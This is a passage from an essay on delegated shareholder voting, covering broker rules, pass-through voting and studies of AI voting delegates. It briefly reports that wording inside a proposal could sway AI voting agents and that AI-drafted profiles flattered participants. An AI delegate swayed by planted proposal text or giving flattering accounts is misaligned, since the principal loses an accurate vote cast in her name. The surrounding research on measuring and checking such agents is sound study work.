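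The list of routine matters has become much shorter. Brokers used to vote silent shares in uncontested director elections, until the NYSE stopped them. Congress then barred uninstructed broker votes on directors and executive pay, except in uncontested elections at investment funds. NYSE's *Application of Rule 452 to Certain Types of Corporate Governance Proxy Proposals* (2012) removed more proposals that brokers had been free to vote on if management supported them, including proposals to make it easier for shareholders to call special meetings. Ratifying the company's auditor stayed on the list, according to *NYSE Eliminates Uninstructed Broker Voting on Certain Corporate Governance Issues*. That vote makes the silent shares count as present, which helps the meeting reach its quorum.

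Rule 452 is a rough version of the rule for when an agent should ask. It lets the broker vote without instructions only where a mistake would probably do little harm. On everything else the broker has to ask, and if it gets no answer, it leaves the vote uncast.

### How the treatment of silence changes a result

Leaving silent shares out of the count can change the result of a vote. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its board opposes a motion. Owners of 36 million shares vote for the motion, owners of 30 million vote against it, and owners of 34 million send nothing. The table shows the votes in millions and whether the motion passes.

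| Treatment of the silent shares | For | Against | If it needs a majority of votes cast | If it needs a majority of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes them | 36 | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| They split in the same proportion as the others | 54.5 | 45.5 | Passes | Passes |
| All of them follow the board | 36 | 64 | Fails | Fails |
| 10 million follow the board, nobody votes the rest | 36 | 40 | Fails | Fails |

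The first row shows current American practice on non-routine matters. Mergers and changes to a company's charter often need a majority of all shares, so silence counts as a vote against them.

In May 2026 the Texas Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to adopt the rule in the second row, which would make brokers vote silent shares in companies listed there in proportion to the instructions they had received. The exchange argued in *In Fortune Op-ed, TXSE Chairman and CEO Unveils Groundbreaking Exchange-Level Reform* (2026) that small investors, as few as 28 percent of whom vote in a given year, had too little effect on results. Lipton (2026), in *So the new Texas Stock Exchange*, pointed out that silence would no longer count as a no on mergers and charter amendments, so a majority of the shares whose owners voted could approve them.

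The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Texas Stock Exchange LLC; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) sets out the method. For each proposal, a broker would calculate the split among customers who had sent instructions, excluding accounts that professionals vote for clients. It would then vote the uninstructed shares in the same proportions, rounding down and abstaining with any left over. If no customer had sent instructions, it would abstain with all the uninstructed shares.

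Here the broker infers a silent customer's preference from almost no information, knowing only that she uses the same firm as the people who replied. The total could still be accurate if silent customers think like active ones, but they may not, and very few may have replied. If the owners of 1,000 shares replied and the owners of 10 million at the same broker didn't, those replies would determine how the broker voted the 10 million. New York State's pension fund similarly objected that the plan would get around majority requirements when few people had voted, and the Council of Institutional Investors warned that the plan might distort results. Supporters, including the fund company Hennessy Advisors, complained about the time and money that companies now spend chasing a quorum.

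The plan also had to comply with the law that bars brokers from voting on directors and pay without the owner's instructions. The exchange argued that it did, because brokers would apply a formula rather than use their own discretion. But they would still be voting without the owner's instructions. The SEC listed this law among its possible grounds for rejecting the plan but never had to decide, because the exchange withdrew the plan on 3 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 13.003* (2026).

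A broker that used a language model to predict each silent customer's vote would face the same difficulty. Its predictions might be far better than the formula's, but the customer would still have given no instruction. A customer who had asked for an AI delegate, however, would have given at least a general instruction.

### Choosing once for many votes

Investors in a mutual fund have less say over votes than a broker's customers do, because the fund owns the shares and its manager normally decides how to vote them. Pass-through voting gives part of that decision back to the investors. As *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced such programmes since 2021. Investors usually choose from a short list of ready-made voting policies, such as one that emphasises environmental and social issues or one based on religious teaching.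 Specialist firms called proxy advisers write most of these policies.

In Vanguard's pilot, 2 percent of the eligible investors chose a voting policy. Vanguard keeps voting on behalf of the other 98 percent, but their silence doesn't show that they approve. Some may trust Vanguard, and others may never have opened the email or may have found no option that suited them. For example, an investor could want stricter climate policies at most companies but not at the one she works for, and none of the options would reflect that.

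A standing instruction is simpler still. ExxonMobil lets small shareholders sign up once to have their shares voted as the board recommends. They can apply the instruction to every question, or exclude contested director elections and major transactions such as mergers. Rule 14a-4 limits a proxy to one meeting, which seemed to rule out such a programme, but in September 2025 the SEC's staff told the company that they wouldn't object. ExxonMobil sends participants a yearly reminder. They can leave at no cost, or stay enrolled and vote differently at a particular meeting.

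Critics object that shareholders can't use the programme to vote against the board by default or to follow an outside adviser, and that joining commits them to positions on proposals nobody has written yet. Defenders reply that joining is voluntary, that small shareholders who vote usually support the board anyway, and that large investors already automate their votes by following proxy advisers. ExxonMobil says small investors own almost 40 percent of its shares, but only about a quarter of those investors vote.

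The programme obeys its participants, but they have told it to defer to someone else's judgment, and on some questions that person has a stake in the answer. Goldman Sachs, which now has its own voting plan, is an example of how this could matter. Hunter reports that in 2025 about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for the bank's two top executives, and the holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. So out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against, and 25 weren't voted. If all the silent shares had followed the board, opposition would have fallen from a third of the vote to a quarter without any shareholder changing their mind about the bonuses. A real programme would enrol only some of those shares, so its effect would be smaller.

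An AI delegate could follow a standing instruction that doesn't always side with the board, such as "support the board except on pay above this level." It is harder to say what the delegate should do about a proposal that its principal didn't have in mind when she wrote the instruction.

### How agency law reads an instruction

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law that American courts often cite, says that an agent must obey the lawful instructions of its principal, the person it acts for. The agent should follow the meaning it knows the principal intended. If it doesn't know, it should read the instructions as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances and the principal's aims. The agent must rely on its understanding at the time it acts, taking into account anything it has learned since receiving the instructions.

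Suppose the cooperative member wrote "oppose any rise in the monthly charges" during an argument about heating bills, and her agent knows this. The agent could reasonably conclude that she meant heating charges and vote for the roof repair. If she wrote the same words the day after losing her job, it should vote no. If the agent knows nothing about why she wrote them, it should also vote no, even if it is confident the repair would be good for her. The agent can use her known aims to work out what she meant, but not to replace her instruction with one it thinks would serve her better.

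This gives an agent more room to infer than strict obedience would, but less than treating the instruction as one piece of evidence to weigh against her voting record. Here the record counts only as far as it helps show what she meant. The *Restatement* also says an agent should tell the principal about facts it knows she would want, such as the rot in the roof beams.

An AI delegate working from a page of general values has a great deal to interpret, while a marked box leaves a proxy holder almost nothing. Asking what is "reasonable" won't settle every case for the delegate. The *Restatement* also treats computer programs as tools, not legal agents. Its duties can therefore guide how a developer designs a delegate, but a person or a company has to be responsible if something goes wrong.

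### AI representatives for fund investors

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Suyash Fulay, Sercan Demir and three colleagues propose giving each fund investor an AI representative to overcome the low take-up of pass-through voting. Investors would still have individual votes, but would not need to read hundreds of proposals each year.

Each investor would first give some background and her views on likely topics, such as climate policy. Some questions would be open-ended, so that a language model could learn the reasons for her views and apply them to new proposals. The fund would ask again from time to time, and before votes on themes it expected. The model would then read the investor's answers and a proposal, and estimate the probability that she would support it. The fund could use one general model for everyone, or train the model further on investors' past choices.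 This training might make it more accurate on familiar topics but less accurate on others.

The fund would combine these estimates in proportion to each person's investment. If investor i has put in sᵢ dollars, her voting weight vᵢ is sᵢ divided by the total invested. If pᵢ is the probability that she supports the proposal, estimated support in the fund is

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ.

For example, a fund might have three investors, who have put in $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. The model estimates that they would support a proposal with probabilities of 0.55, 0.2 and 0.9. Weighted by investment, support is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 51.5 percent.

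The proposal leaves open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before calculating support. With rounding, the first and third investors count as full supporters, and support rises to 70 percent. If the model had put the first investor at 0.45, support would be 20 percent with rounding and 46.5 percent without it. Rounding therefore turns a small change in one uncertain estimate into a large change in the result.

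Unrounded probabilities also give the right total on average if they are well calibrated, meaning that 55 percent of investors assigned a 0.55 probability of supporting the proposal really do support it. But they give less influence per dollar to investors whose votes the model predicts less confidently. At 0.55, the first investor's stake is split almost evenly between yes and no, so it adds a net tenth of its weight to the yes side. The third investor's stake, at 0.9, adds four-fifths of its weight. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that models predict the opinions of some groups better than others, so the groups they predict badly would lose influence. They also cite evidence that detailed personal information reduces this gap in accuracy.

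The fund then has to turn estimated support into a vote. It could vote its shares in the same proportions or vote them all with the majority. If it votes them all with the majority, 51.5 percent support means every share is voted in favor, and the model's error on a single investor could reverse the fund's entire vote. Voting in proportion limits the damage from such errors and preserves the minority's votes.

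Investors would receive notices explaining their representative's decisions and could add context or correct its mistakes. Many corrections would help only with the next vote, because the notices would arrive after the representative had voted. A fund could send the planned vote in advance, but with hundreds of proposals a year, few investors would read every notice. If the fund asked investors only when their answers were likely to affect the result, it would consult the richest ones most often.

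In the proposal's second stage, the representatives would predict how investors would vote after studying each ballot item. This changes what counts as a correct prediction. To check an ordinary prediction, the proposal recommends asking investors to vote on past ballot items and comparing their votes with the model's. To check an informed prediction, researchers would have to brief the investors first. If an investor would vote no in a hurry and yes after an evening's reading, a representative can't match both votes. Fulay and colleagues warn against imposing one "correct" preference. They suggest showing people the reasoned position so that they can accept or reject it, which would make the prediction advice and leave the decision to the investor.

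They compare their representatives with an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors, proposed by Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore (who is also one of their co-authors). The assembly would hear from experts, debate ethical trade-offs and write voting guidelines for the fund's manager. Its members could change one another's minds, which separate AI representatives could not do. But very few of the fund's investors would take part directly, and people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline.

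No fund has yet tested the scheme. The 2 percent take-up is a reason to try it but also a warning, because choosing a policy from a menu takes less effort than teaching a representative, and most investors didn't do even that. If they didn't teach their representatives either, the model default would decide much of the fund's vote, even though the total would be presented as the views of millions of individual investors. A pilot should report separately how accurate the representatives are for people who provided a lot of information, a little, and none. For the last group, it should also compare the model's votes with leaving the shares unvoted.

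### Whose principles Proxy IQ applies

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is already in use, but it starts from the manager's view of what is good for investors. Large managers vote at thousands of meetings a year and have long bought research and recommendations from two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division but was giving his own opinion, blames this partly on regulation. He traces it to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to its members. Managers came to believe they should vote on everything, and a manager that won't abstain needs a recommendation even when it has no opinion.

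JPMorgan announced in January 2026 that its asset management business had stopped using outside advisers for US shareholder votes. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* quotes an internal memo that describes Proxy IQ as an AI-powered tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings." CNBC's *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors* reports that the bank no longer needs anyone else to collect data or recommend votes. *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026), from the law firm Fenwick, goes further and describes the platform as managing every aspect of the voting process. The memo is more direct evidence, but it describes a tool for analysis and doesn't establish that software makes the final decision.

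J.P. Morgan Asset Management votes according to its own principles. Its *Investment Stewardship* says that the firm votes on its "reasonable judgment of what will best serve the long-term interests of our clients", and that it has voting guidelines for each region. This is the trustee view, since the firm infers its clients' interests and makes one judgment about them for a great many people. If a client would happily accept lower returns for a stricter climate policy, the firm may still use her money to vote against it, and this would not necessarily be a mistake under its standard.

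A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that JPMorgan, which attacked the advisers as gatekeepers, may be becoming one itself. The bank can reply that it owes its clients a legal duty and manages their money, whereas an adviser has no investment at stake. Either way, replacing ISS with Proxy IQ changes which institution exercises judgment but gives the investors no more say than before.

### An agent that votes like ISS

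The political scientist Andrew Hall built two such systems to see how they might work, as he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. The first was a personal agent, for which Hall worked with Anthropic's Claude to write down his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the agent a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, on the grounds that the proposal presented a contested ideological question as a matter of human rights, and Hall recognised the reasoning as his own.

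That was a good result on a hard case, but it was only one case, and Hall already knew which vote he wanted. His written values could also have supported the other vote, since the proposal asked for a report and he had said he favoured transparency. The agent had to decide which of his values mattered more. If someone else had listed the same values but had different priorities, the agent would have cast the wrong vote for her and explained it in her own words.

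Hall's second agent was meant to imitate ISS. He wrote instructions based on the firm's principles, such as holding boards accountable and linking pay to performance, and tested the agent on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it matched ISS on over 90 percent of them.

A 90 percent match with an individual investor would be more impressive. ISS applies general policies to many companies, so the agent was largely following a written rulebook and didn't have to discover what one person cared about. The sample is also small. If the agent agreed on 32 of the 35, its true rate could plausibly be from about 78 to 97 percent. Hall doesn't report testing the successful instructions on new proposals or comparing the agent with a simple rule such as always voting no, so the figure may overstate how well the agent does.

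How often the agent agreed with ISS also depended on wording. The rate changed noticeably when the instructions emphasised "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". These phrases mean different things, so some change is reasonable, but an investor might choose either one without realising that it would change her votes. Hall concluded that handing votes to an AI moves much of their ideology into the instructions rather than removing it. Whoever writes the instructions for a large manager's system therefore has a lot of power over the results, even if a human approves each vote.

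Hall found that text inside a proposal could also sway the agents, which lets proposal writers influence other people's votes. He recommends using such agents as one adviser among several, and wants developers to warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse the agent's recommendation.

The same check would work for instructions. Before a vote, the agent could restate its principal's instruction in several ways she would consider equivalent and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the agent should show her the proposal and ask how to vote. If she doesn't reply, it should mark "abstain", because the board may vote any item she leaves blank on a signed card.

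## Experiments that compare agents with the people they act for

Hall tried his personal agent on a single proposal. In a stricter test, the agent and the person separately answer the same new questions, and researchers calculate how often their answers match. If some agents get the person's instructions and others get the person's past choices, researchers can also learn which better predicts the person's answers.

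### Instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran such a test with 267 American adults, taking unusual care over incentives. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. One pair offered a smaller sum for certain or an 80 percent chance of a larger one. The person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang compared with the agents' answers. Participants didn't know about this comparison, so they had no reason to stick to what they had written.

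Each person's bonus depended on one decision, drawn at random from either their own new choices or those an agent had made for them. Someone who wrote the agent a careless prompt could therefore receive a smaller bonus.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they matched the person's new choices.

| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
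| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's past choices matched slightly more of that person's decisions than agents given the person's own prompt, and the difference was statistically reliable. An agent that knew nothing about the person (first row) matched 65 percent, so the model's default behavior accounts for most of the best agent's 74 percent. Learning about the person added at most nine points.

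Two past choices worked as well as the prompt only if they came from harder questions, presumably because most people answer easy questions alike. For the same reason, a cooperative member's agent may learn more from her vote on one divisive motion than from her votes on ten unanimous ones.

The AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so these preferences could be put into words, but most people didn't do it very well. Their prompts averaged 239 characters and often used words like "highest" and "chance", while the AI's averaged 1,546 and more often mentioned "expected value". An agent could therefore draft an instruction from its principal's record for her to read and correct, which is harder to do with a list of old votes. Draft quality varies by model, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its drafts reached only 71 percent.

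Prompts did worst for people whose choices were hard to reduce to a rule. Suppose someone prefers a smaller prize for certain to an 80 percent chance of a larger one. Dividing both chances by four leaves a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 percent chance of the larger. Under standard theory, her preference should stay the same, but many people switch to the larger prize. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each person's choices. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals. Each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices.

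How well people write instructions can also affect what they get. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. In a collective decision, members who write clear instructions would have more accurate delegates than other members, even if everyone had the same software.

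### When instructions and choices conflict

The odds that the cooperative member's agent gave to her instruction and her voting record were invented, but these results allow a rough estimate of realistic odds, at least for lotteries. The agent given the prompt and the agent given the choices disagreed on 25 percent of questions. Every question had two options, so exactly one agent was right each time they disagreed. The agent given the choices finished three percentage points ahead overall, so it must have been right in about 56 percent of the disagreements, which is odds of only 1.3 to 1 against the instruction. When the two agents agreed, they were right about 80 percent of the time.

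An agent therefore has good reason to ask when the prompt and the record conflict. If it asked only in those cases, about one question in four, and people's answers matched their later choices, the match rate would rise from 74 to about 85 percent. A rule for choosing between the two without asking would probably fall well short of that, because each is wrong in nearly half of the conflicts.

Ellis and Huang also built agents that received both kinds of information. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training methods give more priority to what users say, but they didn't test this. If a member has said "oppose any rise" but always voted for maintenance, her agent's vote could depend on which company's model it runs on, and she is unlikely to know this when she picks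 an app.

Claude's habit probably lowered its accuracy somewhat here, unless it was good at spotting the cases where the prompt was right. Lower accuracy doesn't make the habit a fault, because a match rate doesn't account for the principal's authority over her own vote.

### Whether people can tell which agent serves them better

Before the test, each participant had to choose whether to give an agent their past choices or their prompt. Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56 percent picked the more accurate one. Ellis and Huang could not distinguish this result from guessing with a sample of this size, though it is also compatible with a little skill.

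Most participants (82 percent) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they were mostly acting on mistaken beliefs. Those who relied on their prompt thought it was the better guide, but on average their choices were a better one. Those who relied on their choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the difference.

The agent with the choices did better for 46 percent of people, the agent with the prompts did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Giving everyone the agent with the choices would therefore have been right for about 62 percent of the people without a tie, which is better than they did when they picked an agent themselves.

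But the label "better" is unreliable here because the two agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so one or two questions often decided which agent came out ahead. Suppose that, for every person, the agents had a 25 percent chance of disagreeing on each question, and the choice-based agent had a 56 percent chance of being right when they disagreed. Luck alone would then put the choice-based agent ahead for about 47 percent of people and the prompt-based agent ahead for about 31 percent, with ties for the other 22 percent, which is close to what Ellis and Huang observed. The pattern of reversals suggests that some differences between people are real, but the experiment is weak evidence that prompts work better for a quarter of them. Participants also could not have predicted the part of the result that was due to luck, so a fair test of their judgment would need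 many more questions per person.

People may misjudge how well an agent represents them, even after helping to build it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent them on home energy. Each person corrected the agent's description of them, tried the agent on a few scenarios, and had it revised if its answers were badly off. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. The people and their agents then answered new scenarios separately, and the agreement between them ranged from good to poor.

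The mistakes had a pattern. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One scenario involved a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on the proposal, the agent supported it and the person opposed it.

None of the participants could have noticed that lean, because each of them saw only one agent. They had also seen their agent's mistakes being fixed, which gave them a reason to trust it on untested questions. Fell calls this an "overtrust engine". Twelve people are far too few to show how common it is, and the participants were satisfied even though they were the people best placed to complain. It would be a serious problem in a vote, because a shared lean can erase a 52 percent majority.

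Fell's interviews also suggest a problem with letting an AI draft the instructions. The AI's descriptions of participants tended to be flattering, and participants were torn about correcting them. One man, described as environmentally responsible, said that "whether I really am is another matter." Others might have left such a description uncorrected, and their agents would then have voted as if it were true.

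People may also choose an agent for reasons other than accuracy. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people in a negotiation game preferred an AI that advised them to one that acted for them, even though delegating produced the highest welfare. Many mentioned trust and control. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried both joining a discussion themselves and having an agent speak for them. They generally thought the agent represented their opinions accurately, but were more satisfied when they took part themselves. Their judgments of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that difference.

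A member who wants to know whether her agent is accurate should therefore test it blind, for example by voting on a dozen old motions before she sees its answers. The lottery experiment shows that a test this small would reveal only a large failing. The platform could also pool all members' results and look for biases that no member could detect from her own results.

### A later choice as the standard

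All these match rates use the person's own later choice as the right answer. That is reasonable for an agent meant to predict, but it can favour one source of evidence over another.

The lottery experiment used people's choices as the standard, and one of the agents had learned from choices. If someone regularly misjudges a certain kind of lottery, that agent can learn the mistake and score a point for repeating it. An agent that follows the person's instruction to take the higher average payment loses a point, even if the person would be grateful on reflection. The reversals raise the same problem, because they may be errors or may show that people value certainty for its own sake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when their words and choices diverge, for instance because they give too much weight to the present or want to look good.

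People can also answer the same question differently within a short time, especially on unfamiliar topics, as Fell points out. Even a perfect agent would then match them less than 100 percent of the time, so an agent's match rate should be compared with how often people agree with themselves. If the member would repeat her own vote only 85 percent of the time, an agent that matches it 74 percent of the time is doing better than it seems.

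One of Fell's participants opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households, and this view was added to the agent's description. When a later scenario proposed such a tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was now neutral. By the match rate, the agent made a mistake. On the mandate view, the agent did what the participant had told it to do, and the participant had changed position without telling it.

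Taking part in a decision can change what people want from it. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after each discussion. Their allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, an agent that perfectly matched the first allocation would be noticeably wrong about the second, so researchers have to decide which one it should represent.

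The agent can even cause the change. Some of Fell's participants read their agent's answer, decided it was better than their own, and adopted it. Researchers who measured agreement after that point would credit the agent for persuasion. Ellis and Huang avoided this problem because their participants did not see the agents' answers before choosing.

A 2017 South Korean deliberative poll provides a standard for judging agents that predict informed views. It surveyed the same citizens several times as they considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built agents from the first-survey records of 498 respondents and put the agents through a simulated discussion. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

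In a separate test with invented citizens, Jang and colleagues let some agents hear one another's arguments and kept others isolated. For five of the six models tested, opinion divided in nearly the same way whether or not the agents heard one another. Much of the apparent change of mind therefore came from the model, not from persuasion. These tests compare groups, so they don't rule out that an agent could predict one person's informed view. But they give reason to doubt an agent's claim that its principal would have come to support the repair after hearing both sides.

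### Judging a representative by the group's decision

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that an agent represents a person well if its participation leads to an outcome for the group equivalent to the one that person's participation would have produced. The agent doesn't have to say what the person would have said.

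They argue that exact imitation is too strict a standard in one way, because many details of what people say make no difference. If the member objects to a draft plan for the roof, "I can't afford this" and "this is beyond my means" should lead to the same revision. They also argue that the standard may be too lenient, because a decision can take several steps, and a small deviation at the first step can grow by the last.

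To define equivalence, let π* be the way the real group behaves and π′ the way it behaves with agents in place of some or all of its members. A decision rule τ turns their contributions into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) lists how much that outcome is worth to each person. The failure of representation is the largest gap, over all the rules τ and valuations Q under consideration, between

the expected value of Q(ω) under π* and the expected value of Q(ω) under π′.

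If the gap is zero, the agents are perfect representatives. Jarrett and colleagues prove that exact copies always meet this standard and that other agents can meet it too.

The definition fits a discussion better than a vote. Suppose the roof repair leads by 30 votes. An agent that votes against its member's wishes doesn't change the outcome, so on this motion alone it counts as a perfect representative. Tests under many rules and in closer contests would reveal the problem, which is why the definition takes the largest gap. But testing an agent on a few lopsided votes shows almost nothing about how well it represents its member. The definition also doesn't account for any objection the member has to a false vote in her name.

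Jarrett and colleagues tried their idea on records from an earlier project, in which 2,290 people in the UK took part in 1,662 small-group discussions. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticism in a given person's place. The input was that person's real opinion on the question, and their opinions and criticisms on other questions. The researchers tested the models on 330 discussions among 462 people who were not in the training data.

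The researchers replaced either one person's criticism or everyone's with criticism from AI agents, then had the mediator revise the draft again. For the people whose criticism was replaced, the new statement scored about as well as the original when the agents were trained, but clearly worse when they were untrained models.

Replacing one participant's criticism was an easy test. The mediator tended to ignore criticism that was out of line with the rest, so even a poor representative did little damage. This can hide differences between representatives. In one example from the study, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well, while the larger one agreed and kept the warning. If the mediator would have ignored the warning anyway, both responses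 lead to the same outcome, even though only the larger model's response conveyed to the group what the participant thought. Replacing everyone's criticism was a harder test, and the larger trained model did noticeably better on it than the others when another AI compared the statements.

A language model scored the new statements by estimating how much each participant would agree with them; no person rated them. The agents, the mediator and this scoring model all came from the Chinchilla family, so they could share weaknesses. If all three undervalued a certain kind of objection, the scores would not drop when it disappeared. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the strongest test and that future work should include it. They also built the agents to simulate decisions, not to replace people in real ones.

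In the experiment, agents that saw a person's earlier opinions and criticisms predicted that person's words much better than agents that saw only a demographic profile. Most delegates would start with less information than these agents, which also had the person's opinion on the question at hand and were filling in the last step of a position the person had already stated.

### From lotteries to policies and votes

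In lottery experiments, the prizes and probabilities are printed on the screen, so people who choose differently differ mainly in their attitude to risk. A standard economic formula for that attitude, fitted to the first 13 choices, predicted the new ones as well as the agent did. Past choices are therefore unusually informative in these experiments. A member's vote on the lift is weaker evidence of how they would vote on the roof, because the two differ in cost, urgency and who benefits. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that agents that a Stanford class trained on students' own politics had little understanding of how their humans would trade one issue off against another.

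Instructions might also do better in politics than they did here. Few people have had to describe their attitude to risk, but "oppose any rise in the charges" is easy to write. On the other hand, the participants wrote their prompts minutes before the test, so the prompts had no time to go out of date. Their choices also affected nobody else, and any choice selected in the draw was certain to count. A voter may think about her neighbours, or vote to make a point because her vote is unlikely to decide anything. The three-point advantage for past choices could easily grow, vanish or reverse when people vote.

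In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policy proposals. They trained each model on the choices of half the people and had it predict those of the other half. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time and several others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

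In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted people's choices better than the rule that people always back their own candidate's proposals. For instance, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, every model predicted this at least 80 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the rule. The models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

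In this test, however, the models knew only a person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation. They had no instructions from the person and no record of the person's own choices, so they would make the same prediction for two people with the same profile. The predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some models also often changed their answer when the order of the two proposals was reversed. An agent like this represents a type of voter, and a member who disagrees with people who share her profile would be worse off with it than with no agent.

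The same predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Estimates of the proposals' popularity based on the choices of 5 percent of participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in their true popularity. Adding the models' predictions for another fifth of participants raised this to about 75 percent. A city could use such an estimate to decide which proposals to study first, without treating the predictions as votes.

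The closest recent test on real elections is in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predicted how nearly 11,000 survey respondents had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American presidential elections. The respondent profiles included ideology, which makes a two-party vote fairly easy to guess. For 2020, both models were right about 85 percent of the time, and Claude's predicted total for the Democrats was off by only 3.1 points.

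Claude's errors were much larger within groups. It put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because Claude almost always gave the same answer. A match rate doesn't show one-sided errors like these. They partly cancelled in the national total only because men and women both vote, and would not have done so in a body made up mostly of men.

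Giving Claude more information about a voter sometimes made its predictions worse. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the profiles, Claude's largest gender error fell by 42 percent and its accuracy barely changed. But removing race moved the predicted Democratic share among Black voters from within a point of the true share to 18.5 points below it. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its largest racial error in two of the three elections. Developers therefore have to compare predictions with real votes for each group, rather than rely on intuition about which personal details to use or on an instruction to be fair.

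Nobody in that study had told an agent how to vote, so it tests one kind of inference but not how well agents do by following instructions. No experiment from 2026 appears to have compared instructions with inference on real votes. A cooperative or a DAO could run one, because it can record how each member votes, which a secret ballot prevents. Members would write their instructions months in advance. Before the vote, separate agents would commit to predictions, one using the instructions, one using past votes and one using both. After the members had voted for themselves, the organisers would count the errors separately for supporters and opponents of each motion. They should also show members the cases where their instructions and votes conflicted, and ask which the agent should have followed.

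## Simulated votes: predicted preferences against predicted interests

Match rates measure how well an agent predicts someone's choices, not how well it judges what is good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees*, by Suyash Fulay, Jocelyn Zhu, Deb Roy and Michiel Bakker, examines how a model's votes change when it estimates a voter's interests instead of predicting her choice.

GPT-4o invented the 100 voters by drawing up a set of traits for each, such as age, income and party, and then writing a biography to fit. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

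They were given 15 policies, each worded in two opposite ways. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or admitting more immigrants. The other five concerned genetically modified food, vaccination, tariffs, water fluoridation and carbon emissions, topics on which experts largely agree.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each voted on every policy. To find each model's default vote, the researchers asked it whether the policy would benefit society as a whole, without describing a voter. In the delegate condition, the model read a person's biography and predicted their vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, and the outcome with the higher total became the vote. A tie counted as a no, and the size of the lead made no difference. The model couldn't abstain or ask questions.

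The invented voters never gave instructions, so the experiment doesn't include an agent that follows an instruction such as "oppose any rise". The paper's "delegate" acts on an inferred preference, and its "trustee" acts on an inferred interest.

### Two formulas for a voter's interests

The researchers added up the welfare scores, which ran from 0 to 100, in two ways. One used exponential discounting, a standard economic method that gives later benefits less weight. The model scored six five-year periods, and if uₜ is the score for period t, the total is

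U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

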